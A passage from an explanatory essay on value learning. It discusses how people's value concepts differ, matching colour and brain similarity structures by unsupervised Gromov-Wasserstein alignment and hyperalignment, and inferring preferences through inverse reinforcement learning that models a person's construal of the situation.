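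People might leave out an example because it doesn't come to mind or because they don't think it fits the value. To find out which, Hanel and colleagues showed 138 acts to Brazilian students and 137 of them to British students, who chose the most suitable value from six options or answered "don't know". The expected value was significantly more popular than any other answer for 94 acts in Brazil and 110 in Britain. British students could recognise saving water as a way to protect the environment, for instance, though British participants in the first study had mentioned it less often than Brazilians. This is good evidence that people in the two countries share much of the meaning of these values.

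Some acts did suggest different values in different countries. For "living your own life and not following the crowd", 83% of British students chose freedom, compared with 1% of Brazilians. In Brazil, 84% chose self-discipline. A machine that learned from the British students to link this act with freedom would have misunderstood nearly all the Brazilians.

Choosing one value from a short list is also easier than deciding what the value requires. Hanel and colleagues cite research showing that Turkish people value equality as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. In Turkey, people who valued equality more supported gender equality slightly less, while in most European countries they supported it more. People can strongly endorse a value without applying it to a case that others consider obvious.

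The example of a value that a person has in mind can also affect what they do. In experiments by Maio, Hahn and colleagues (*Applying the value of equality unequally*), participants who first thought about a typical example of equality divided points between people more equally than those who thought about an unusual one. This suggests that a general commitment to equality doesn't always come to mind when people act. *Value Instantiations* similarly finds that values predict behaviour better when the behaviour is a typical example of the value.

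### From the circle to a particular choice

If Paul fits the circle, a machine can summarise his ten ratings with two numbers for his position and one for how highly he rates values overall. It could estimate these three numbers from an incomplete questionnaire and use them to fill in the missing answers. The machine would then need less data from Paul, provided it also checked how well his known answers fitted the circle.

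Predicting his attitudes would be harder. When the European survey's measures of values were compared with eight questions about people's lives, the strongest correlation was 0.33, between tradition and how religious people said they were, which explains only about 11% of the variation in religiousness. Single acts are even harder to predict, because they also depend on the situation. In the study of daily life, the values behind people's acts ranked in a substantially different order from the one people gave for their values in general.

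Even a perfect prediction of Paul's ratings, whether from the circle or from a language model tested on survey answers, would not show whether he would split the lottery money. Hanel and colleagues found that 14 of the 25 Brazilians who gave examples of equality mentioned equal opportunities. Paul thinks the two workers had an equal chance, so he could give equality the highest rating and still leave the money with the winner, while Nora could give it the same rating and split the money. To tell them apart, a machine would need data on what each of them thinks equality requires when two people have had the same chance but only one has won.

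## Matching colour judgments and brain activity between people

Nora and Paul could both give equality the highest rating and still mean different things by it. A machine that compares their answers word by word would not detect this, because the comparison treats Paul's "equality" as matching Nora's. Researchers who study perception have the same problem with colour. Two people may both call a tomato red, but the shared word doesn't show that red relates to other colours in the same way for both of them.

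Unsupervised alignment matches the items in one similarity structure to the items in another without assuming in advance which ones correspond. It uses only the distances within each structure, and researchers use the items' names only afterwards, to check the result. The method works well for colours and for the brain's responses to pictures. But in the main studies researchers had to pool people into groups, so it is unclear how well any two individuals would match. The method also compares only similarities, so it can't show how much anyone cares about the things it matches.

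### Matching by distance alone

Suppose Nora rates how different three colours look. She puts red and orange 2 apart, orange and blue 4 apart, and red and blue 5 apart. Paul rates the same colours, but somebody has replaced the names in his table with X, Y and Z. His X and Y are 5 apart, Y and Z are 2 apart, and X and Z are 4 apart.

Only one matching fits. X and Y must be red and blue in some order, and Y and Z must be red and orange in some order. Red is the only colour in both pairs, so Y is red, X is blue and Z is orange.

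Now suppose Nora and Paul both put every pair 3 apart. All six ways of matching the three colours with the three letters then fit perfectly. If only two of the three distances are equal, two matchings fit perfectly. The method therefore works only when each item has its own pattern of distances to the rest.

With 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible matchings, far too many to try them all, but Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport can search for a good one. Ordinary optimal transport finds the way to move something, such as piles of sand, from one set of places to another with the least work. It needs to know how far each starting place is from each destination. Gromov-Wasserstein transport instead compares how pairs of points relate in one space with how pairs relate in the other, as Peyré (2026) explains in *Gaussians are not closed for Gromov–Wasserstein*. This suits colour judgments,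 since nobody can measure the distance between Nora's red and Paul's X.

The method looks for the table of numbers Γ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² × Γᵢₖ × Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j in Nora's structure, D′ₖₗ is the distance between items k and l in Paul's, and Γᵢₖ is how much of Nora's item i the method assigns to Paul's item k. The sum runs over every combination of i, j, k and l. With n items, each row and each column of Γ must add up to 1/n, so the method can't assign all of Nora's colours to just one of Paul's.

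If the method assigns red to Y and orange to Z, it compares Nora's distance between red and orange with Paul's distance between Y and Z, and any difference adds to the sum. The correct matching in the first example gives a sum of 0. Swapping red and orange raises it to 0.44, and swapping orange and blue instead raises it to 4. The method can also divide an item among several counterparts, and researchers then read the shares as probabilities.

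### Ninety-three colours

In *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues applied this method to judgments of 93 colours. Masafumi Oizumi, one of the researchers, said in a University of Tokyo press release that they first had to separate people's experience of colours from the words for them.

The participants were 426 people with ordinary colour vision (colour-neurotypical) and 257 people who reported being colour-blind and whose results on an online vision test were consistent with this (colour-atypical). Most of the colour-atypical group probably had a red-green deficiency. Participants saw two coloured circles for a quarter of a second and rated how different the colours looked on an eight-point scale. They rated every pair twice, and the researchers excluded people whose two sets of ratings didn't agree well.

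The 93 colours form 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody judged more than 162 of them. Kawakita and colleagues therefore pooled people into groups of 128 and used 75 ratings from each person. This gave 9,600 ratings per group, or about two per pair. They fitted a map of the colours to these ratings and took the distances between colours from the map.

The search for a matching can get stuck on one that no small change would improve, even though a better one exists. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran it 200 times from random starting points, varying how strongly it favoured dividing colours among several counterparts, and kept the result with the smallest sum. They used the colours' identities only afterwards, to calculate the matching rate. The top-1 rate is the share of colours whose true counterpart received the largest assignment, and the top-5 rate is the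 share whose true counterpart received one of the five largest.

They repeated the procedure for 20 random pairs of groups, with these average results.

| Groups compared | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotypical with neurotypical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Atypical with atypical | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Neurotypical with atypical | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Guessing | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

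Within each population, matching colours by their distances alone paired about half of them correctly, and the correct match was among the top five candidates for nearly all of them. Between the two populations, the method did little better than guessing. The colour-atypical groups placed reddish and greenish colours much closer together than the neurotypical groups did.

Researchers usually compare two similarity structures by pairing items by name and correlating the two tables of distances, a method called representational similarity analysis. In the examples from Kawakita and colleagues, the correlation was 0.88 between two neurotypical groups, 0.91 between two atypical groups, and 0.66 between a neurotypical and an atypical group. Many researchers would consider even 0.66 substantial agreement. In simulations, however, pairs of structures that all correlated at about 0.7 had matching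 rates ranging from nearly perfect to chance. Researchers therefore can't tell from a correlation whether distances alone could identify the items.

Translating between the two populations may still be possible despite the failed match. A machine that knew which colours corresponded could use the many distances that agree and learn separately about reds and greens. The two populations used slightly different versions of the task, with different numbers on the scale and different positions for the circles. This may have lowered the matching rate a little, but it wouldn't explain why reds and greens moved closer together, as red-green deficiency predicts.

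All the participants were native English speakers, so both populations had the same colour words. A machine that relied on those words would have treated "red" and "green" as about equally far apart for everyone. It could make the same mistake with "fair" if Nora and Paul relate the word to their other concepts differently.

### From groups to individuals

Two groups can match even when their members don't. Suppose half the population compares animals by habitat, like Nora, and the other half by size, like Paul. In a random group of 128, usually 41% to 59% would be like Nora. Any two such groups would have similar averages and would probably match well.

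Something like this may have happened with the colour-atypical participants. Their deficiencies varied in severity, yet their groups matched each other slightly better than the neurotypical groups did. Each of the 20 repetitions also drew two groups of 128 from only 257 colour-atypical participants, so the repetitions mostly reshuffled the same people.

Kawakita and colleagues also tried groups of 16, 32 and 64, but only groups of 128 gave results clearly above chance in every sample. They estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 judgments from each. In their experiment, neurotypical participants made 324 judgments in about 40 minutes, so 4,000 would take more than eight hours. They plan to collect complete sets of judgments from individuals.

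Researchers can already map each person's colour judgments if they use fewer colours. Zimnicki and Rogers, in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, asked people to compare 58 colours three at a time and made a separate three-dimensional map for each person. A person's own map predicted their remaining judgments better than other people's maps did, and people fell into two clusters. So individuals differ in stable ways even in how they judge colour, and pooling their data would hide those differences. The differences may still be small enough for a machine to make good use of someone else's map.

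A researcher can also save time by choosing better questions. In *Is subjective perceptual similarity metacognitive?*, Moharramipour, Zhou and colleagues designed an experiment with 30 faces, which make 435 pairs. In each trial, a person ranks four faces by their similarity to a fifth, which gives six comparisons. A program then picks new sets whose ranking it can't yet predict but which it estimates the person will rank consistently. About 300 trials are enough to estimate one person's distances between all 30 faces.

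They plan to have each person do this on two days. They can then check whether two tables from one person agree more than tables from different people, and so avoid mistaking unstable answers for individual differences. A similar procedure might make it practical to match individuals on a few dozen colours or values.

### Identical distances and different experiences

Even a perfect match between two people wouldn't show that they have the same experiences. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen describes John Locke's thought experiment in which tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to another, though both call tomatoes red. Allen argues that someone who saw red differently would see every other colour differently too, but the overall structure might stay the same. Similarity judgments would then not reveal the difference.

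Moharramipour and the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau wrote an open review of the 2023 version of the colour study. In *Response to Open Review of Kawakita et al., 2023*, the study's researchers reply that they assume only that identical experiences would produce identical structures. A match is therefore necessary for two people to have the same experience, but doesn't prove that they do. The researchers also revised the paper to make more limited philosophical claims.

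Results from language models are a good reason for this caution. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) compared people's colour judgments with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kawakita and colleagues report that language models can produce a colour structure that aligns with neurotypical people's, but don't conclude that the models experience colour.

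The assumption the researchers kept is also open to doubt, because similarity judgments depend on which features a person attends to. Nora and Paul could produce different tables for a set of faces even if each face looked exactly the same to Nora as it did to Paul.

Moharramipour and colleagues suspect that similarity judgments are less arbitrary than this implies. They hypothesise that the harder a person finds it to tell two faces apart, the more similar the faces seem to that person. To test this, they plan to blend one face into another in 1,000 steps and measure how many steps it takes before someone notices a change. If it takes 250, the two faces are four just-noticeable differences apart. In a pilot with four people, each person's similarity judgments fitted their own ability to tell faces apart better than they fitted other people's.

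If this holds in a larger sample, researchers will have an independent check on similarity judgments about faces. A similar check for values is hard to imagine, because researchers can't blend freedom into equality in 1,000 steps. A machine would have to learn separately which features of freedom and equality Paul was comparing.

Whether two people experience colours the same way matters less for value learning than for philosophy. If Paul's experience of colours were inverted relative to Nora's, but he sorted, named and chose them exactly as she does, a machine could use her data to choose paint for him without making mistakes.

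### Rotating brains into a common space

The matching items are often known, for example because Nora and Paul watched the same film in a brain scanner. A machine can then use an easier method than unsupervised alignment. But the same small patch of brain tissue may respond to different things in different people. A decoder, a program that learns to identify what someone is seeing from their brain activity, may therefore work on Nora and fail on Paul even if their brains represent the film in the same way.

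Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment in 2011 to solve this problem. The method treats a brain's response to each moment of the film as a point, with one coordinate for each measured location in the brain. It then rotates Paul's points until the response to each moment lies as close as possible to Nora's response to the same moment. If X contains her points and Y contains his, the method looks for the rotation Q that minimises

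‖X − QY‖²

which is the sum of the squared distances between corresponding points. Mathematicians call this a Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. Kawakita and colleagues use the same step to draw two groups' colours on one map, but they take the correspondences from the unsupervised matching. With more than two people, hyperalignment rotates everyone towards a common average.

Here is an invented example with only two locations in each brain.

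| What they see | Nora's response | Paul's response | Paul's response after a quarter-turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car chase | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| A kiss | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| A new picture | not measured | (−3, 1) | (1, 3) |

Paul's response to the car chase looks nothing like Nora's before the rotation, but matches it afterwards. A decoder trained on Nora can then decode his response to a picture she has never seen. Rotation doesn't change the distances between Paul's points, so it can't make the two brains' responses match if their structures differ. If the decoder works on new pictures, the two brains share some structure.

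The mathematics also gives the minimum amount of data a new person must supply. With no noise, the method needs as many shared moments as there are dimensions, provided that no moment's response is a combination of the others. That means two moments in this example and 20 in a 20-dimensional space. Real scans are noisy, so Paul would need to supply many more, but only enough to find the rotation. Other people could supply the much larger amount of data needed to train the decoder.

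Neuroscientist Michael Bannert and his colleagues also trained a program on brain scans of people looking at coloured rings, then used it to work out which colours new people were seeing (University of Tübingen, *signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing*). Andreas Bartels, the study's other author, told Science News that each brain could instead have had its own unique pattern for each colour (*Your red is my red, at least to our brains*).

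The 2025 study involved 15 people and used red, green and yellow. It suggests that brains share some of the patterns that stand for particular colours, as well as the distances between them. It doesn't settle whether people's experiences are the same, and Science News calls the answer "a resounding maybe". The proposals to read values from brains would require finding out what someone wants, which is much harder than telling three colours apart.

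### Scenes in mouse and human brains

Hyperalignment assumes that a picture has the same place in everyone's structure. Takeda, Abe and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised alignment reveals structural commonalities and differences in neural representations*, tested this by matching brain responses using only the distances between them.

Takeda and colleagues used electrode recordings of individual neurons in 32 mice that saw 118 black-and-white photographs of natural scenes, 50 times each. They combined the neurons of 16 mice into a "pseudo-mouse" and matched it with a pseudo-mouse made from the other 16. For humans, they used scans of eight people who had all seen the same 515 pictures, and matched four of them with the other four. They repeated the analysis for ten random divisions in each species. The table gives the average matching rates for some regions.

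| Species and brain region | Matching rate | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, primary visual cortex | 93.6% | 0.85% |
| Mouse, anteromedial visual area | 100% | 0.85% |
| Mouse, lateromedial visual area | 47.4% | 0.85% |
| Mouse, visual part of the thalamus | 2.8% | 0.85% |
| Mouse, part of the hippocampus | 0.8% | 0.85% |
| Human, primary visual cortex | 21% | 0.2% |
| Human, ventral temporal cortex | 11% | 0.2% |
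| Human, retrosplenial cortex | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Human, medial temporal lobe | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Takeda and colleagues think the human rates are lower because scans from outside the skull are noisier than electrode recordings and because each human group had only four members. Even so, the method picked the right picture out of 515 about one time in five using activity in the primary visual cortex.

Takeda and colleagues also counted how often the chosen picture belonged to the right category, such as chairs or elephants, whether or not it was the exact match. This happened 37% of the time in the primary visual cortex and about 41% in the ventral temporal cortex, compared with 18.7% for guessing. Among the wrong choices alone, about 20% were in the right category in the primary visual cortex, hardly better than guessing, and about 34% in the ventral temporal cortex.

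The ventral temporal cortex therefore seems to keep related things together in a similar way across groups, even when the method can't identify the exact picture, as when it confused dining tables with chairs in some regions. A match this coarse could still help a machine learn values, because it might learn that one of Paul's concepts belongs with kindness and care without learning which of Nora's concepts matches it.

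### The mouse thalamus

Takeda and colleagues were surprised that unsupervised alignment matched only 2.8% of the pictures for the mouse thalamus. This region sends signals directly to the primary visual cortex, where the matching rate was 93.6%. The two pseudo-mice's thalamic structures did correlate, at about 0.4, when the researchers kept the pictures' identities and compared distances in the usual way.

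Two structures can correlate strongly even when matching them by distances alone pairs the wrong items. In an invented example, Nora and Paul rate the distances between two fruits and two animals.

| Pair | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and peach | 2 | 2 |
| Cat and dog | 3 | 3 |
| Apple and cat | 9 | 10 |
| Apple and dog | 10 | 11 |
| Peach and cat | 10 | 9 |
| Peach and dog | 11 | 10 |

The two columns correlate at 0.97, mainly because both people put the fruits far from the animals. But unsupervised alignment also depends on the small differences within each group. Paul's peach has exactly the same distances as Nora's apple, and his apple has the same distances as her peach, so the alignment would swap the two fruits and match only half the items correctly.

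The method did worse in the thalamus, where it matched pictures more or less at random. The mice's thalamic structures may really differ, or the recordings may have been too noisy to show the small differences between pictures, even if the structures were the same. Researchers could test for noise by splitting the 50 showings of each picture in half and matching a pseudo-mouse's responses in one half with its responses in the other. If that failed too, the low matching rate between mice would not be evidence that they differ.

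Correlations don't predict matching rates well between visual areas either. Takeda and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 and a matching rate of 89.4% between the anteromedial and anterolateral areas. The correlation between the primary and lateromedial areas was 0.53, but the matching rate was only 2.2%.

Takeda and colleagues also tried to match individuals, in both mice and humans, but the results were statistically unreliable. Their successful group matches therefore have the same limitation as the colour study, because two groups could match even if many of their members did not.

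The human brain regions where matching failed may be more relevant to values than the visual ones. Takeda and colleagues suggest that the retrosplenial cortex and the medial temporal lobe vary more between people because they combine many kinds of information and depend on context. Paul's idea of fairness probably also combines many kinds of information and depends on context. Mazurchuk and colleagues found that brain responses to abstract words can be consistent across people, but that doesn't mean the distances between those responses could be used to identify the right word.

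### From colours to values

Colour is an unusually favourable case for matching judgments between people, because most people have similar eyes and see much the same range of colours from early childhood. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that children's colour judgments form a structure close to that of adults, with slight differences by age, although children's use of colour names changes a lot as they grow. This suggests that the structure depends more on perception than on learning words. People have no sense organ for fairness, and children learn much of what they know about it from other people.

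Objects are closer to values than colours are, because people have to learn what objects are for. In the 2023 version of *Is my 'red' your 'red'?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also matched judgments of 1,854 natural objects, but the 2025 article covers only colours. Success with objects would show that unsupervised alignment can work for learned concepts, though not that it works for abstract ones.

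Researchers could try this matching on individuals' values without asking anyone for 4,000 judgments. In the study by Coelho and colleagues, 152 people each arranged 57 values on a screen, and one such arrangement gives the distances between all 1,596 pairs of values. A flat screen can show only two dimensions, and a single arrangement may not be very reliable. But if each person did the task twice, researchers could check whether that person's two arrangements matched before trying to match them with anyone else's.

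The circular structure of values may be a bigger problem than the amount of data. If Schwartz's ten values were evenly spaced around a circle, 20 matchings would fit perfectly, because the method could rotate the circle to any of ten positions and also flip it. One of these matchings would pair Paul's power with Nora's universalism and his achievement with her benevolence. Takeda and colleagues warn that circular structures can lead to such shifted matchings. Hues also form a circle, but the 93 colours evidently differed enough in other ways for the method to tell most of them apart. Real values aren't evenly spaced, but the gaps between them may be too similar for noisy data to show which matching is correct.

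A few known correspondences would remove most of this ambiguity. Establishing that Nora and Paul mean the same thing by "power" would leave only two of the 20 matchings. Establishing the same for a second value would leave only one, unless that value is directly opposite power. A machine could first match words that Nora and Paul apply to the same examples, then use the distances to match the rest.

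Research on AI models supports combining the two kinds of evidence. In *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) took one model trained on images and another trained on text, and roughly aligned their representations without using any known image-caption pairs. Their method first matched clusters of images with clusters of captions, then found a single rotation for all the data. With up to 1,000 known pairs, it did much better than existing methods designed for few pairs. People's concepts may not be as easy to align, because each model had far more data behind it than any one person could give.

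Even the correct matching wouldn't show which end of a dimension Paul prefers or how much he cares about it, because it is based on distances. These two things matter most for his choices. Nora and Paul could agree on how similar every pair of values is, even if she cares most about benevolence and he cares most about power.

Unsupervised alignment would be most useful for detecting when one word has two meanings. Suppose Nora and Paul judge the similarity of values and of several situations, including the lottery, a card game and a quarrel over sweets. Kawakita and colleagues expect that adding relationships will identify each item more precisely. If the method then matched Paul's "fair" with Nora's "within the rules", a machine would have reason not to use her judgments about fairness to predict his. It could instead ask him what he thinks should happen to the lottery money, and what he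 would give up to make it happen.

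## Inferring what someone wants when they see the situation differently

Often a machine can't ask people what they want and has only a record of what they did. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who stands in the bike lane while waiting to cross a busy road. An observer who assumes that she knows about the bike lane might conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle.

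An observer can avoid this mistake by inferring how she sees the road as well as what she wants. Rane and colleagues wrote a program that does this in simple mazes, and most people can do it too. But the program chose between only two ways of seeing a maze, both supplied by the researchers. A machine can't work out which possibilities to consider from behaviour alone. It can use what it has learned about other people, but then it will tend to misinterpret anyone unusual.

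### The standard formula

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine starts with a record, written ζ, of the situations a person was in and what she did in each. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each reward function R is, given that record:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

P(R) is the prior, the probability the machine assigned to R before it had any data. P(ζ | R) is the likelihood, the probability of her actions if R were what she wanted. Dividing by P(ζ), which is the same for every reward function, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

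To calculate the likelihood, the machine usually assumes that in situation s, a person takes action a with a probability proportional to

exp(Q(s, a) / σ)

where Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect after taking the action, and σ says how erratic she is. If one of two options is worth 2.94σ more than the other, she will choose it 95% of the time. Economists use the same formula but explain the randomness differently, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the person always takes her best option, for reasons that the observer can only partly see.

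The reward she can expect depends on what each action leads to. The standard method assumes that she plans with the true probabilities of what will follow, written T. Rane and colleagues replace T with T̃, the probabilities she actually plans with, and infer both unknowns together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

T̃ represents her construal, the simplified version of the situation that she plans with. People often have good reason to simplify. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, give the example of a driver who wants to overtake. She has to keep track of the car ahead and another in the passing lane, but she can safely ignore a car parked at the side of the road. In their model, a good construal includes as few objects as possible and leads to a plan that works in the real situation.

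### Alice and the two cafés

Rane and colleagues give the example of Alice, who wants a cup of coffee and would much rather go to a family bakery than to a fast-food restaurant. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and she doesn't realise that she could walk through some of the surrounding buildings, which are unlocked. She goes to the restaurant, and an observer wrongly infers that she prefers it.

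Some invented numbers show how wrong the observer could be. Alice makes three trips. On the first two, the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. On the third, the courtyard gate is open and she goes to the bakery. On each trip, she has a 0.95 chance of going to the café she prefers among those she thinks she can reach, and otherwise goes to the other one. Before the first trip, the observer thinks she is equally likely to prefer either café.

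A reward-only observer assumes that Alice knows she can always reach both. If she preferred the bakery, the probability of these three trips would be 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.0024. If she preferred the restaurant, it would be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.045, which is 19 times as high. The observer is therefore 95% sure that she prefers the restaurant.

A joint observer also considers whether Alice has noticed the unlocked buildings, and starts by giving all four combinations the same probability.

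| Alice's preference | Unlocked buildings | Probability of the three trips | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Noticed | 0.0024 | 0.25% |
| Bakery | Overlooked | 0.857 | 90.25% |
| Restaurant | Noticed | 0.045 | 4.75% |
| Restaurant | Overlooked | 0.045 | 4.75% |

The joint observer is 90.5% sure that she prefers the bakery, and 95% sure that she has overlooked the buildings.

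The third trip is essential. After only two trips, the joint observer would give the bakery a probability of 33%, because someone who thinks she can reach only one café reveals nothing about her preference by going there. The reward-only observer would already be 99.7% sure that she prefers the restaurant. Modelling Alice's construal at first only keeps the machine from being confidently wrong. To learn what she prefers, it still needs to see her choose when she believes she has more than one option.

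The machine could arrange such a choice by telling her that a building is unlocked. If she then walked through it to the bakery, the joint observer would assign a probability of 99.5% to her actual preference, while the reward-only observer would assign it only 50%. A machine might also mistake her new route for a change of taste. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier methods that allow for people's mistakes assume that the way people act stays fixed over time.

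### Three mazes and a hundred people

Rane and colleagues tested both kinds of observer on mazes. Each maze has a starting point, a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blocks of blue squares. Nobody can cross a dark blue square, but some blocks contain light blue squares, called notches, that people can walk through. Someone who overlooks a notch will treat the whole block as an obstacle.

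The researchers simulated four people, one for each combination of noticing or overlooking the notches and preferring the pink or the yellow goal. Each was simulated in three of these grids, for twelve routes in total. Someone who overlooked the notches could reach the pink goal in only one grid, so the person who overlooked them and preferred pink went to the yellow goal twice and the pink goal once, much like Alice. The reward-only program confidently inferred that this person preferred yellow, while the joint program correctly inferred a preference for pink. When the simulated people noticed the notches, the two programs did about equally well.

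The researchers then showed 100 people replays of the same routes. Participants said whether each simulated person had realised they could walk through notches, and whether that person preferred the pink goal.

| Simulated person | Participants who identified the preferred goal |
|---|---|
| Noticed the notches, preferred pink | 99% |
| Overlooked the notches, preferred pink | 70% |
| Noticed the notches, preferred yellow | 98% |
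| Overlooked the notches, preferred yellow | 98% |

Participants' judgments of the preferred goal correlated at 0.970 with the joint program's and at 0.757 with the reward-only program's. Each correlation is based on only four scenarios, so neither is very precise. The one scenario where the reward-only program was confidently wrong provides better evidence, because 70% of participants got it right. The other 30% made the same mistake as the program.

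Participants also learned from the instructions that notches can be hard to see, that people might not be paying attention to them, and that everyone picks their preferred goal if they think they can reach it. So participants, like the joint program, knew in advance which two construals were possible and how people would plan. The experiment shows that people can reason about a construal once somebody has described it, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless more features, and that a simple model like theirs would clearly be insufficient for them.

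The mazes also differ from the lottery in that Alice is missing a fact and would change her route if somebody told her. Nora and Paul both know that moving three dollars will leave each worker with three. They have the same T̃, so this model can't represent the difference between seeing the lottery as a card game and seeing it as a case of unequal sweets.

The model Banerjee and colleagues use comes closer, because the reward a person plans with omits anything she leaves out of her construal. Suppose Nora and Paul both dislike unequal pay, and both dislike overturning a fair draw. If Nora is thinking only about the pay and Paul only about the draw, they will make opposite choices even though they have the same reward function. A machine could test this by reminding Paul about the pay. If he then split the money, he probably hadn't been thinking about the pay. If he still left the money with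 the winner of the draw, the machine would have to look for a difference in his values or in his concept of fairness.

### How much a wrong construal can cost

Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse a machine can do if it ignores construals. They compare a machine that models the person's construal with one that doesn't, and measure how much reward each would earn for her in the real situation. The difference is at most

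γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × D

The discount γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Rmax is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step. D measures how far her construal is from reality. Each action has its own sum of the differences between the true probability of each outcome and the probability she plans with, and D is the largest of these sums. It ranges from 0 to 2.

With a discount of 0.9, the limit is 90 × Rmax × D. But the total reward must be between −10 × Rmax and 10 × Rmax, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on add up to 10. No mistake can reduce it by more than 20 × Rmax. The limit exceeds this when D is above 0.22, which takes an error of only about 11 percentage points in the probability of an outcome. Alice is certain that an unlocked building will stop her, so her D is 2 and the limit is 180 × Rmax, nine times the largest possible loss.

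Rane and colleagues conclude from the formula that the risk grows rapidly with the mismatch. But the formula gives an upper limit, which can only show that the loss is no larger than a certain amount. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which first proved the limit, provides evidence that the loss can be large.

In their example, one action leads to a good state that earns 1 at every later step, and another leads to a bad state that loses 1 at every later step. Suppose the first action never fails for the machine, but one time in ten it fails for the person demonstrating the task and leads to the bad state. A machine running a standard program matches how often the person ended up in each state, so it chooses the bad state one time in ten. With a discount of 0.9, it earns 7.2 instead of the possible 9. The formula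 allows for a loss of 18, ten times the actual 1.8. If the first action had always failed for the person, the machine would always have chosen the bad state and lost the full 18.

Viano and colleagues suggest training the machine against an opponent that sometimes takes over and makes the worst possible move. In the example, this removes the loss completely if the opponent's strength matches the size of the mismatch. In their experiments, the method did slightly worse than the standard one in some cases with a small mismatch. They also studied people and machines in physically different environments, such as two cars that handle differently. Alice's mismatch exists only in her beliefs, so a machine would have to estimate its size from her behaviour.

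### Preferences and planning errors

The joint observer assumes that Alice sensibly pursues what she wants within her construal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could learn without any such assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The machine knows exactly what she would do in every situation, written π, and has to find p and R such that

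p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. The machine therefore can't rule out any reward function, however much behaviour it observes. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious, since observing a person in enough different environments can resolve them.

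Three absurd explanations fit whatever Alice does. She may want nothing and just happen to behave this way, she may want only to perform exactly the actions she performs, or she may want to avoid exactly those actions but always choose what she wants least. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits just as well, in which she wants the reverse and plans against her own wants. If the joint observer had thought Alice just as likely to aim for the café she liked less as the one she liked more, the probability it assigned would fall from 90.5% to 50%, and observing more trips would not change that.

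Researchers usually deal with such problems by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π. The absurd ones contain little else, so they are close to the shortest possible. Reversing a sensible explanation lengthens the program by only a couple of minus signs.

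A realistic explanation is probably longer. It would have to include, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are short in any reasonable programming language, but they only conjecture that the realistic ones are longer. Even if the conjecture is false, we still can't use simplicity to tell a realistic explanation from its reverse.

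*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches a similar result by counting unknowns. If a person faces ten situations with two options in each, her behaviour gives the researcher ten numbers, but her rewards, discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to involve 211 unknowns. Economists often deal with this by assuming that people's beliefs are correct, but Alice's aren't. They can also assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. In a study of professional tennis, researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, and could then estimate their beliefs about where to serve.

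Observing how a person reaches a choice might help show what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who stays in against a confident opponent. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his manner that he has the better cards. She makes the same choice in both cases but reaches it by different steps. A researcher who could read those steps would still need to know which ones represented his cards and which represented his manner. The proposals to read values from the brain face the same problem.

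### Borrowing assumptions from other people

People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share some "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. One is presumably that few people seek out worse coffee.

Something similar seems to happen with words. Rane and colleagues (2024) discuss the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and no amount of pointing will settle which. But people still learn each other's languages, probably because they expect others to divide up the world roughly as they do.

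A machine could use the same assumptions as its prior, which would rule out the most absurd explanations. A prior drawn from other people can also help in more ordinary ways. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that learned route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16–24%. Most drivers presumably share the concept of a road and want similar things from a route.

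The same kind of prior can mislead a machine about someone unusual. The joint observer initially assumed that half of all people overlook the unlocked buildings. The table shows what it would infer from Alice's three trips had it assumed a different share.

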